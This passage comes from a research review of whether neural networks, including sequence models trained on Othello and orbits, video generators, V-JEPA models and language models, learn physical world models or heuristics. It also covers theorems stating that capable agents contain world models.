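| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
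|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The networks that update a memory did better than the transformer on the line, perhaps because they only have to store one position and change it at each step. Training on Othello lowered the transformer's D-IB but barely changed its R-IB.

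To find out what the networks relied on instead, Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of different boards that allow the same next moves with pairs that don't. The Othello transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for the first kind of pair and 0.63 for the second. All five kinds of network tested showed such a gap, both in Othello and on the line, so they tend to confuse states that have the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to reproduce the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

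A network that groups states by their legal moves can still hold more detailed information about them. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations in the Manhattan network, but that nearly every intersection can still be decoded individually. The grouping also limits the effect of some mistakes. If the network confuses two intersections that both allow only north and east, its next turn will still be legal, and it may recover its position afterward.

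Learning to predict moves evidently also taught the Othello networks more than the probe suggests. When the researchers trained transformers to judge which player had more discs, one already trained to predict Othello moves was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one trained from scratch.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive bias scores do better on such tasks. They combine the scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and give the size of the correlation with accuracy but not its sign. The correlation calculated from their published scores is negative, about −0.96 for a task about discs on the edge of the board, so networks with higher combined scores did worse. Much of the negative correlation comes from one untrained network with an extreme score, and R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy. Still, the combined score does not reliably predict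 how well a network will transfer.

### Was the test or the training at fault?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined why the orbit network failed, starting with its 7,000 coordinate bins. Each bin begins as a random list of 768 numbers, so neighboring bins start out no more alike than bins at opposite ends of a solar system, and the network has to learn from data which ones are close together. After training, a linear probe recovered a bin's coordinate from its list with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit, translated into these numbers, became four fuzzy clouds.

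In smaller experiments with waves, they found that the error in this map of space followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With far more data, the improvement slowed down.

The network predicted positions very accurately despite its poor map, so its later layers must have made up for much of what was missing in the bins. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the map a "deal breaker" on the grounds that a network that can't work out distances can't work out gravity.

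Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the fine-tuning instead. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe on the network without changing its weights. The probe's estimates of the force correlated with the true values at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. After they fine-tuned the whole network to predict the force, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning had made the planet's speed and its distance from the star harder to decode. The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, and Internò and colleagues think that such narrow data led the network to discard variables that were necessary elsewhere.

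Fine-tuning can evidently damage what a network has learned, so a network may fail afterward even if it had the knowledge before. But the probe doesn't show that the network used a force to predict orbits. The probe's estimates were off by about 25 percent on average, and a good representation of distance might be enough to produce them. The failure after fine-tuning matters either way, because people often adapt networks to new tasks by fine-tuning them.

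In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) report a result that supports the suspicion that the method of adaptation is part of the problem. They fine-tuned orbit networks with 25 force labels per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions of the force, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. An ordinary network scored 0.34, even though gravity always points from the planet to the star, so its direction can be found from their positions alone. The best variant, which used positions relative to the star, scored 0.54. Like the best Manhattan network, it also had an additional training objective about how its internal state changes. These scores come from one training run per network.

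### Two positions or a hundred

Liu and colleagues then gave the network continuous coordinates instead of bins, so nearby points were similar from the start. Small errors accumulated as the network fed its own predictions back in, and the predicted planets often fell into the star or flew off. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the network less sensitive to such errors. With the best amount of noise, it predicted orbits more accurately than the best network with bins, whatever the amount of data.

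The new network still didn't represent forces very precisely. It was given up to 100 earlier positions, and probes recovered the shape of the orbit from its activity better than they recovered the force. The network seemed to have learned Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, but not Newton's later explanation of them by gravity. The researchers then gave another network only the current position and the one before it.

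| Positions the network could see | Ellipse, R² | Force, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Two positions are enough because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it toward the star. Repeating this step simulates the orbit. A network that can see a hundred positions can instead work out the ellipse and continue along it.

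A standard transformer can therefore represent force almost perfectly if its inputs and training favor this, so the original network's failure is not inherent to transformers. But accurate prediction alone was not enough to produce that representation. The network that saw 100 positions predicted orbits better than the one that saw two, because averaging over many positions makes it less sensitive to noise, yet it represented force less precisely. Similarly, one of the changes Christou and colleagues made reduced the error in a planet's predicted position by about two-thirds but made its angular momentum, which should stay constant, drift more.

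Liu and colleagues did not test whether their network could use the force for any new task. All their orbits were around a star of the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. Training therefore did not require the network to learn the part of Newton's law that relates gravity to mass.

### Is an ellipse a heuristic?

An undisturbed planet orbiting a single star follows an ellipse, whatever its mass and starting speed. In its generality, the ellipse is more like the formula v√(2h/g) for the ball and the table than the rule "half the speed". Combined with Kepler's rule for how fast a planet moves along its orbit, it also gives the planet's position at any time. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) draws a similar distinction between two versions of an imaginary machine from Kepler's day. One maps dates directly to angles in the sky, while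 the other first calculates where the planets are on their orbits and then derives the angles.

It seems best to call the ellipse a world model with narrow dynamics. Like an orrery, it describes how planets move but not what would happen if something disturbed them. Whether this limitation matters depends on the training data. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets and calculated every orbit from Kepler's equation, so an ellipse was enough to describe every training example.

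New tasks can distinguish the two models. Suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1 with speed 1, in units where GM, the gravitational constant times the star's mass, is also 1. A collision then suddenly raises the planet's speed to 1.2, or the star's mass suddenly doubles, or both happen at once. The table shows the planet's distance from the star when it reaches the opposite side of its orbit, calculated from Newton's laws. Each predictor is told about the change but given no positions after it.

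| Change | Actual distance | Continue the old ellipse | Simulate, mass fixed | Simulate, mass adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faster planet | 2.57 | 1 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| Heavier star | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.56 | 1 | 2.57 | 0.56 |

A network that fits ellipses could recover from the collision by fitting a new one, but positions from before the collision would distort the fit for as long as they remained in its input. The two-position network should recover almost at once, because both of its positions soon come from the new orbit. A second large planet would be a harder test for the ellipse-fitting network, since the orbits would no longer be exact ellipses.

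The two-position network would probably fail on the heavier star. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so they don't determine how strongly the star pulls. In this respect the network is like the simulator with gravity fixed at Earth's value, which worked for the high table but not for the Moon. A network given three or more positions could in principle infer the mass of an unfamiliar star, but it would have to be trained on stars of many masses. With the longer history, it might also go back to fitting ellipses.

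## Video and language models in unfamiliar physical situations

The orbit networks received coordinates, but a video model has to find the ball in the picture before it can predict where the ball will go, and a language model has to work from a description. Researchers usually test video and language models by changing the speeds, the objects or the physical laws and checking only the output. These tests are closer to real use than probes are, but they make it harder to explain why a model got something wrong.

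### Balls faster than any in training

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators from scratch on clips of simple shapes moved by a physics engine. In the easiest clips, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. Others show two balls colliding head-on or a ball falling along a curve. The generator receives the first three of 32 frames and produces the rest. In training, the balls had a radius between 0.7 and 1.5 units and a speed between 1 and 4 units per second. The tests used radii of 0.3 to 0.6 and 1.5 to 2, and speeds of 0 to 0.8 and 4.5 to 6.

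Constant speed is about the easiest motion to simulate. Frames are a tenth of a second apart, so a ball at speed 5 moves half a unit per frame, and a simulator only has to repeat that step. A video generator with 310 million weights, trained on 3 million clips, did this almost perfectly within the training range. Its average error in speed was 0.012, of which the measuring method alone could account for 0.010. Outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. A smaller generator had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 there after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips.

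The wrong clips tended to resemble training clips. When Kang and colleagues trained a generator only on very slow balls (1 to 1.25) and very fast ones (3.75 to 4), balls that started at a medium speed drifted toward the slow or fast speeds. With a narrower gap, the generator reproduced most of the missing speeds correctly. In collisions, errors likewise stayed small when the new pair of speeds was surrounded by training examples and grew large when it lay outside them all.

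Kang and colleagues describe this as mimicking the closest training example, which seems slightly too strong. A generator that copied the nearest training speed would be off by an average of 1.25 for speeds between 4.5 and 6, and 0.6 for speeds between 0 and 0.8. Some tests changed only the ball's size, so copying the speed would cause no error. If tests of size, speed and both were equally common, and the speeds were evenly spread, pure copying would give an average error of about 0.7. The actual error was 0.427, which suggests that the generator moved partway toward the right speed. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found something similar for still images. Its generators could draw circles only slightly outside the range of sizes they were trained on, but they did better than copying the nearest example at every out-of-range size except one.

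Simulation could also produce a pull toward familiar values. The people who chased a virtual soccer ball behaved as if they averaged its gravity with Earth's, and a simulator that averaged observed speeds with familiar ones would make errors like these. Another of Kang and colleagues' experiments is harder to reconcile with simulation. They trained a generator on red balls and blue squares, then showed it three frames of a blue ball. The ball turned into a blue square. Red squares likewise turned into balls, and these changes occurred in all 1,400 tests. In similar tests with other pairs of attributes, the generator kept color over size or speed, and kept either of those over shape. Color and shape always went together in the training clips, but the opening frames clearly showed each object's shape, and simulating its motion would not change that shape.

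These generators were small and date from 2024. Kang and colleagues also trained Stable Video Diffusion, which had already learned from internet videos, on the constant-speed clips. Its errors were larger both inside the training range (0.051) and outside it (0.908). This result comes from one older model and very artificial clips, so it is weak evidence about current video generators.

### New combinations of familiar objects

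An unfamiliar scene can also consist entirely of familiar parts. To test this, Kang and colleagues used a two-dimensional world with eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, that fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of the eight kinds, so there were 70 possible combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing and asked ten people which of the generated clips looked physically wrong.

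| Combinations in training | Looked wrong, familiar combinations | Looked wrong, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The six combinations in the smallest training set already included every pair of object kinds. A physics engine computes collisions pair by pair, so a model that had learned the rules for each pair should also have handled the new scenes, but this one mostly failed. With 60 combinations it did much better, but each new scene then closely resembled some training scene, so a good score could reflect either general rules or many memorized examples.

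The number of clips rose along with the number of combinations, from 0.6 million to 6 million. The added variety probably contributed more to the improvement than the added clips, because every generator trained for the same number of steps and six combinations were enough for good results on familiar scenes.

How a generator produces its frames may also matter. Kang and colleagues' generators are diffusion models, which refine a whole clip at once. *ViDecide* (November 2026) used puzzles to compare this method with generating one frame after another. One of the training games was Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, and its training puzzles had at most three boxes. The whole-clip method solved almost none of the test puzzles that had four or five boxes, or that used larger boards of a second game. The frame-by-frame method solved between 32 and 51 percent, and additional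 training that used the model's own videos raised this to between 38 and 74 percent.

This is the best sign so far that a video model can go beyond the sizes it was trained on. But a Sokoban move follows the same rule however many boxes there are, so a longer puzzle mainly requires repeating a familiar step more times, while a ball at an unfamiliar speed requires a step of a new size. Nobody seems to have repeated Kang and colleagues' speed test with both methods, which would show whether generating frames in order helps there too.

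### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test babies by showing them an impossible event, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and measuring whether they look longer than at a possible one. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted the method for V-JEPA, the predecessor of the V-JEPA 2 model whose activity researchers have probed. V-JEPA turns the first frames of a clip into an internal representation and predicts the representation of the later ones. The measure of "surprise" is the prediction error:

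surprise = average of |predicted representation − actual representation|

Researchers tested V-JEPA, a video model that had not been trained to recognize impossible events, on matched pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible. The model passes a pair if its prediction error is larger for the impossible clip. V-JEPA passed 98 percent of the pairs in the IntPhys collection, 66 percent in GRASP and 62 percent in InfLevel. Guessing would pass 50 percent. Versions trained on as little as 128 hours of video still did well on IntPhys.

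V-JEPA did well when an object vanished or changed shape, but it did no better than untrained networks on collisions and on solid objects passing through one another. A rule that things carry on smoothly could explain this pattern, because a vanishing ball breaks the rule but a ball that glides smoothly through a wall does not. Garrido and colleagues suggest other explanations, including the low frame rate and the rarity of object interactions in the training videos.

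*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) then made the test harder with realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. In one group of four clips, for example, a ball's path either has a brick in it or is clear, and the ball either bounces or rolls straight on. Each motion is therefore possible in one clip and impossible in another.

| Model (scores from 2025) | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
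|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B, a video predictor | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | none given | 53.8% |
| People | none given | 96.4% |

The lower model scores on IntPhys 2 are barely above chance. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. A program that guessed at random on the 1,012 videos would score about 52.6 percent in the best of twelve independent runs. The human score came from a single majority vote of three viewers per video.

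V-JEPA's drop from 98 to 54 percent may reflect limits in perception and memory rather than a lack of the relevant physics. Both collections test mostly the same principles, such as that hidden objects continue to exist, but in the second the objects are harder to see and the model has to remember them for longer. V-JEPA processes three or four seconds of video at a time, and these videos last about ten. A simulator that lost track of the ball while the camera turned away would fail in the same way. The table also covers models from mid-2025 or earlier, so it doesn't establish a limit on current ones. In June 2026, Esmati and colleagues used the internal activity of several video models to tell the two kinds of IntPhys 2 clip apart with 55 to 68 percent accuracy, so the collection was still difficult for that generation.

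Babies learn from far less visual input than these models, though perhaps from better input. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (December 2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50 percent on IntPhys 2, which is chance. In their tests, V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored only 52 percent, several points below its score in the original study.

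Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough. Their result is weak evidence for this, because a test can't show which training was better when every model scores close to chance. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, found that the child-trained model passed about 80 percent of the tests of continuous motion in an easier collection. But its score fell to 54 percent when they counted only the prediction error at the place and time of the violation, so most of its apparent success came from other parts of the picture. The same scoring raised the result for a larger V-JEPA model trained on internet videos from about 68 to 73 percent.

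Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, give the clearest reason to doubt latent prediction error as a measure of physical surprise. In November 2026 they showed the video model V-JEPA 2 clips of a sphere falling toward either a solid platform or an opening. The sphere then either stopped at platform height or kept falling.

| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
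|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

V-JEPA 2 had the higher average error for the stopping sphere in both settings. Anyone who tested it only above the opening would have concluded that it had learned that unsupported objects fall. A rule that moving things keep moving would give the same four results. So might a tendency, unrelated to physics, to have higher error on motionless video. In a separate experiment with a smaller V-JEPA 2, clips that repeated a single frame produced larger errors than the originals.

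A simulator with faulty physical laws, in which platforms don't stop anything, would also fit the results in the table. But Hristov and colleagues' result shows that a larger prediction error doesn't generally mean the model has recognized an impossible event, which was one way to interpret the earlier successes. IntPhys 2 was designed with the same kind of reversal, which may partly explain why scores on it are so low.

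### Pulleys described in code

Language models can answer questions about machines they haven't seen. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave four models the code for drawings of pulley systems and asked for the mechanical advantage, the factor by which a system multiplies the pull on the rope. With a factor of 4, pulling in 4 m of rope raises the load by 1 m. A simulator could find the factor by computing how far the load rises when a given length of rope is pulled in.

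Counting pulleys is a quicker way to estimate a system's mechanical advantage, and it is sometimes right. A single pulley fixed to the ceiling has a mechanical advantage of 1, so counting works. A single pulley that moves with the load has a mechanical advantage of 2, so counting fails. Adding a fixed pulley to redirect the rope leaves the advantage at 2, which makes the count correct, but adding a second makes it wrong again. Robertson and Wolff added such pulleys to weaken the link between the count and the answer, but a link remained. They then designed two further tasks, each comparing two systems with the same number of pulleys.

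| Task | Score | Guessing | Could a shortcut score as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the factor, from 1 to 5 | 23–26% | 20% | Probably, by counting pulleys |
| Choose between a working system and scattered parts | 71–92% | 50% | Yes, by checking whether the parts line up |
| Choose between a working system and a connected one that lifts nothing | 46% and 55% | 50% | Neither shortcut helps |

In the first task, the number of pulleys predicted the models' answers better than anything else. GPT-4o's answers also depended slightly on the true factor after Robertson and Wolff controlled for the pulleys and ropes, so it may have done a little more than count. GPT-4o was also the model that scored 55 percent on the last task, just above chance. But it didn't tend to get the same pairs right when Robertson and Wolff swapped left and right, which a model that understood those systems should do.

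The sequence of tasks is a good way to rule out shortcuts one at a time. It can't show where the models went wrong on the last task, because they first had to reconstruct the layout from lists of coordinates. A model that understood the mechanics perfectly but got the layout wrong would also fail. Asking which parts touch would have tested whether the models had the layout right. The models were three versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, tested between early 2024 and May 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the design would still be useful for testing a current model.

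### Learning by moving blocks

Models may need to act on objects to learn how objects behave, as children seem to. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, using pictures of towers of two to four cubes. In one task, the model had to say how far to shift an off-center top block. It learned either by trial and error, with a reward that reached its maximum of 20 when the block was perfectly centered, or from examples of the right answer. Other versions learned to judge whether a tower was stable, or to move a block that lay on the ground beside the tower.

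| Trained to | Tested on | Trial and error | Right answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center the top block | The same task | 20.0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Center the top block | Judging stability | 0.62 or 0.79 of 1 | 0.62 of 1 |
| Center the top block | Centering a block on the ground | −0.2 of 20 | −0.3 of 20 |
| Lift a block onto the tower | Centering a block on the ground | 5.4 of 20 | 19.3 of 20 |
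| Judge stability | Photographs of real towers | 0.60 of 1 | 0.59 of 1 |

(The study gives two different figures for the first score on judging stability, where guessing earns 0.5.)

Both kinds of training led to near-perfect scores on the trained task but poor transfer to most others, and trial and error had no clear advantage. In these towers, the top block falls if it is off-center by more than half its width, so a model that can measure the offset needs only one comparison to judge stability. The trained model measured the offset almost perfectly in the first task but made little use of it in the second. Even before the training, probes could read both the offset and the tower's stability from the original model's activity.

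Some of the failures have less to do with physics. The model that had learned to lift blocks by trial and error kept giving two numbers when the new task asked for one, and counting only valid answers raises its score from 5.4 to 12.8. A block on the ground also has to move farther than a misplaced top block, so the third row partly tests distances beyond the training range, like Kang and colleagues' fast balls. An older model that had practiced centering blocks needed fewer examples than an untrained one to learn to judge stability, so it had learned something useful for the second task, although it couldn't apply it immediately.

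The study is a limited test of learning by interaction. A child playing with blocks makes thousands of connected moves and feels the blocks' weight, whereas in the main experiments the model was given one picture, gave one answer and received one number, and was never shown a tower falling. In a further version, the model was shown the results of two earlier moves before making its own, but what it learned didn't carry over even to the one-picture version of the same task.

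### Changing the laws

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about falling objects, so they can often answer ordinary physics questions without examining the scene. *NewtPhys* (June 2026) tested this by hiding the object each question was about, such as the one whose mass the model had to estimate. Of 31 models, 12 scored higher with the object hidden, most of them among the larger models. Their correct answers must have come partly from general knowledge or from hints in the question.

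Changing the laws of physics in a test helps show whether a model relies on what it observes or on what it has read. If a video shows a ball falling slowly, the two approaches should give different answers. *InfiniteWorld* (2026) uses simulated videos that vary gravity, friction, bounciness, air resistance and a sideways deflection. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses text, describing invented worlds in everyday words so that familiar physics terms can't prompt a memorized answer.

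Results so far are mixed. *NewtPhys* also asked 54 models "what if" questions about scenes with a moved or resized object, or with a tenth of normal gravity. The models did reasonably well overall but worse when gravity was lower. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) let language models experiment in worlds where, for example, heavier objects fall more slowly, without telling them what to look for. The models left some oddities uninvestigated and only partly identified the altered laws.

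Even a clear failure in an altered world has several possible explanations. Suppose a model is shown a video of balls falling on the Moon and then predicts that the ball from the low table will land 2 m away, when the right answer is 5 m. It may have misjudged the slow fall, simulated the throw with Earth's gravity, or applied the rule "half the speed". Stating the Moon's gravity in the question would rule out the first explanation. Asking about the high table would distinguish the other two, because simulation with Earth's gravity would give 4 m and the rule would give 2 m. Few tests include such follow-up questions.

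Overall scores are even less informative about the cause. In *TriPhysBench* (November 2026), models had to solve physics problems from videos. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest average score for correct answers of the six models, at 0.50, while GPT-5.5 led on the problems that depend on measurements. Each problem requires seeing what the video shows, remembering the right physics and calculating, so a score of 0.50 could reflect a weakness in any of these. Newer models than these two are already in use.

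### Handing the physics to a program

A language model that can run code can describe a scene to a physics engine and use the result instead of predicting the motion itself. By this report's definition, the system as a whole then simulates, even if the network has learned only rules of thumb. The system should also handle unfamiliar values as well as the engine does, and an engine can compute the motion of a ball at 6 units per second as easily as at 4.

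The remaining errors occur when the model sets up the simulation or reads its result. For the throw on the Moon, the model has to enter a gravity of 1.6 m/s². If it leaves the usual 10, the engine will return 2 m, the answer for Earth. Even if the setup is right, the model may still report where the ball stopped rolling rather than where it landed. Such errors are more likely in longer problems. If each of five steps independently succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole procedure succeeds only 59 percent of the time.

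*PhysMent* (September 2026) measured how well seven language models solve physics problems by querying a simulator. GPT-5.5's best score was 51.4 percent, with up to five rounds of queries, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 66.7 percent with up to twenty. GPT-5.5 solved 80.6 percent of the easy problems about a single physical concept, but most models solved fewer than 40 percent of the hard single-concept problems. On those, the models had more trouble with carrying out a series of precise queries than with the physics.

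Access to a simulator also doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on it. DeepSeek R1 got 48.5 percent of the answers right, close to GPT-5.5, but scored lowest on basing its answers on the simulator's output. It apparently drew more on prior knowledge. Similarly, the people who misjudged the tilted glasses of water could have imagined the tilt but mostly didn't. Prior knowledge is a reasonable substitute on Earth, but relying on it in an altered world would lose the simulator's main advantage.

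A physics engine's output is also hard for a language model to interpret, because it consists of long lists of positions and velocities. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) had a language model write small programs that detect events in this output, such as a bounce or a ball rolling over an obstacle. Their method keeps a program if it describes similar motions similarly and adds information to what the programs already kept provide. Language models reasoned better about the resulting list of events than about the raw numbers. The programs work across many scenes in one simulated environment, but each new environment needs its own set.

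Memery and Subr also used the events to turn a goal stated in words into a program that scores each attempt, so that an ordinary search could find the best action. The scoring program is another possible source of error, even when the engine's physics is correct. If the goal is for a ball to bounce off a wall and then land on a target, but the program checks only the landing, the search may find a direct throw that never touches the wall.

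## What theorems say about agents and world models

A theorem can cover every agent that reaches a certain level of skill, whatever its design, while tests on a particular network show only what that network learned. An early attempt was the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite for the claim that every good controller of a system must have a model of it. According to *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), the theorem proves only that some optimal controller acts as a fixed function of the system's state, and that function could be as trivial as taking the same action in every state. More recent theorems make the old claim precise for agents that can pursue many goals, and for agents that stay competent when their environment changes.

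### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that is given a goal and acts in an environment with a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P. The probabilities for every combination of s, a and s′ form a world model that includes the dynamics, because one can use them to work out how the environment is likely to develop under any course of action.

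A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but it must satisfy

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

where δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 has to achieve it at least 40 percent of the time. When this holds for all goals up to depth n, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

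|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the limit is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. With δ = 0.5 it rises to √(0.5/25), or about 0.14. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) would need goals 501 steps deep for the limit to be 0.1.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot throws a ball at a bucket from a fixed spot and hits it half the time. Its goal is either to press a left button and then make 25 throws with at most k hits, or to press a right button and then make 25 throws with more than k hits. The robot has to commit itself with its first action. If k is 5, it should press the right button, because more than five hits are almost certain. If k is 20, it should press the left one. The value of k at which it switches reveals the hit rate it expects. (Each throw counts as two steps, returning to the spot to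 throw and getting the required result, so the depth is 51 with the button.)

| k | At most k hits | More than k hits | Best possible robot presses | Robot with δ = 0.5 presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 79% | Right | Right |
| 11 | 35% | 65% | Right | Either |
| 12 | 50% | 50% | Either | Either |
| 13 | 65% | 35% | Left | Either |
| 14 | 79% | 21% | Left | Left |

The best possible robot first presses the left button at k = 12 or 13, and dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. A robot with δ = 0.5 can take the worse bet if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It may therefore first press the left button at any k from 11 to 14, which gives an estimate between 0.44 and 0.56. Both robots' errors are well within the theorem's limits, which have to hold for every probability and depth.

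The limits are much less reassuring for rare events. If the bucket tips over in one throw in a hundred, the limit at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability of tipping. The bucket stays upright for all 25 throws 78 percent of the time, so even the best robot bets on no accidents, just as it would if accidents were impossible. An agent can therefore excel at all these goals without knowing whether a rare accident can happen.

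Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With the longest goals, the recovered probabilities were off by an average of 0.155 for agents trained for 500 steps and 0.031 for those trained for 10,000. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, so the procedure seems to tolerate uneven skill. But the researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, not that agents built without one acquire it. After 10,000 steps, an agent had tried each action in each state about 100 times, enough to estimate the chances of five equally likely outcomes to within about 0.03. Most of the remaining error was therefore probably in the agents' own models.

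### Agents that look one step ahead

When n is 1, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit. Richens and colleagues prove that no better formula exists for agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead straight to the goal. A robot that gets one throw will throw hard if hard throws hit 90 percent of the time and soft ones 20 percent, but also if the figures are 30 and 10 percent. It might also throw hard when both throws are equally good, whatever their hit rate. An observer can learn from its choices at most which throw is better, not how often either one hits.

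A short-sighted agent can therefore act optimally with just a list of the best action for each situation and goal, which is a set of heuristics. Most tests of physical judgment ask for one immediate answer, such as whether a tower will fall, so a good score on them doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

### Random choices, hidden states and uneven skill

The theorem assumes that the environment's laws never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible damage. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, sees the complete state and never chooses at random. The agent doesn't have to be good at every possible goal, because the proof uses only about n bets for each transition probability.

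*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. A robot that tosses a coin to pick a button can succeed at least half as often as the best possible robot, yet you can't learn anything about the hit rate from its choices. The extension therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. Its limits are also looser, at about 0.18 instead of 0.1 for P = 0.5, 25 throws and δ = 0.

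Cifuentes also found simpler bets for agents that don't randomize, which compare streaks. Suppose a robot hits the bucket 20 percent of the time. Seven misses in a row (21 percent) are slightly more likely than a hit on the next throw (20 percent), but eight misses (17 percent) are less likely. If a robot bets on seven misses over a hit, but on a hit over eight misses, it expects a hit rate between about 19 and 20 percent.

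The extension to partial observation is more surprising because it applies even to an agent that sees nothing. It does so because Cifuentes defines the goals by what really happens. A blindfolded robot that has to choose between at most 12 hits and more than 12 must know the hit rate to choose well, even though it will never find out whether it succeeded. If the goals concerned only what the robot's sensors registered, it could do perfectly without knowing anything about the world. The proof also lets the agent wander at random until it reaches the right place, and Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for being slow.

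*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead defines success by observations. Different hidden worlds can then produce the same observations, so good performance no longer determines the hidden transition probabilities. It does require a memory that distinguishes between histories that lead to different observations, much like the causal states that Brodjian and colleagues used to explain which networks keep track of a board. In the fully observed case, Nayebi also assumes only that the agent's failure rate is low on average, which is more realistic, but the error due to failures then doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) goes further and considers agents that have to work out from their own experience which task or environment they are in.

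Real agents probably don't meet the original theorem's main condition. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a less than optimal agent that acts only on the current state and the goal can't keep its failure rate below a fixed limit at every goal depth, unless that limit is complete failure. Small shortfalls multiply over many steps, so an agent that does each step 99 percent as reliably as the best agent succeeds 37 percent as often over 100 steps and 0.7 percent as often over 500. In theory, an agent with a high failure rate can still have an arbitrarily accurate model if the goals are deep enough, but few real agents will hold their failure rate steady at such depths.

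Lu and colleagues therefore check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In a simulated maze with 625 positions, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when the task depended on transitions that had passed the check, but it often went in circles when a similar task depended on transitions that had failed. The check requires a good estimate of each transition's true probability beforehand, so it can be used to audit an agent in a known environment but not to learn about an unknown one.

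They also prove that a policy, meaning the agent's complete set of choices, isn't enough to identify the world it acts in. If an agent does badly at some goals, one can construct a different world where the same behavior would be competent. For example, the earlier robot that overshoots its bucket on the Moon would look competent on Earth. An observer who assumes the robot is competent will therefore infer Earth's physics from its choices, even though the robot is on the Moon.

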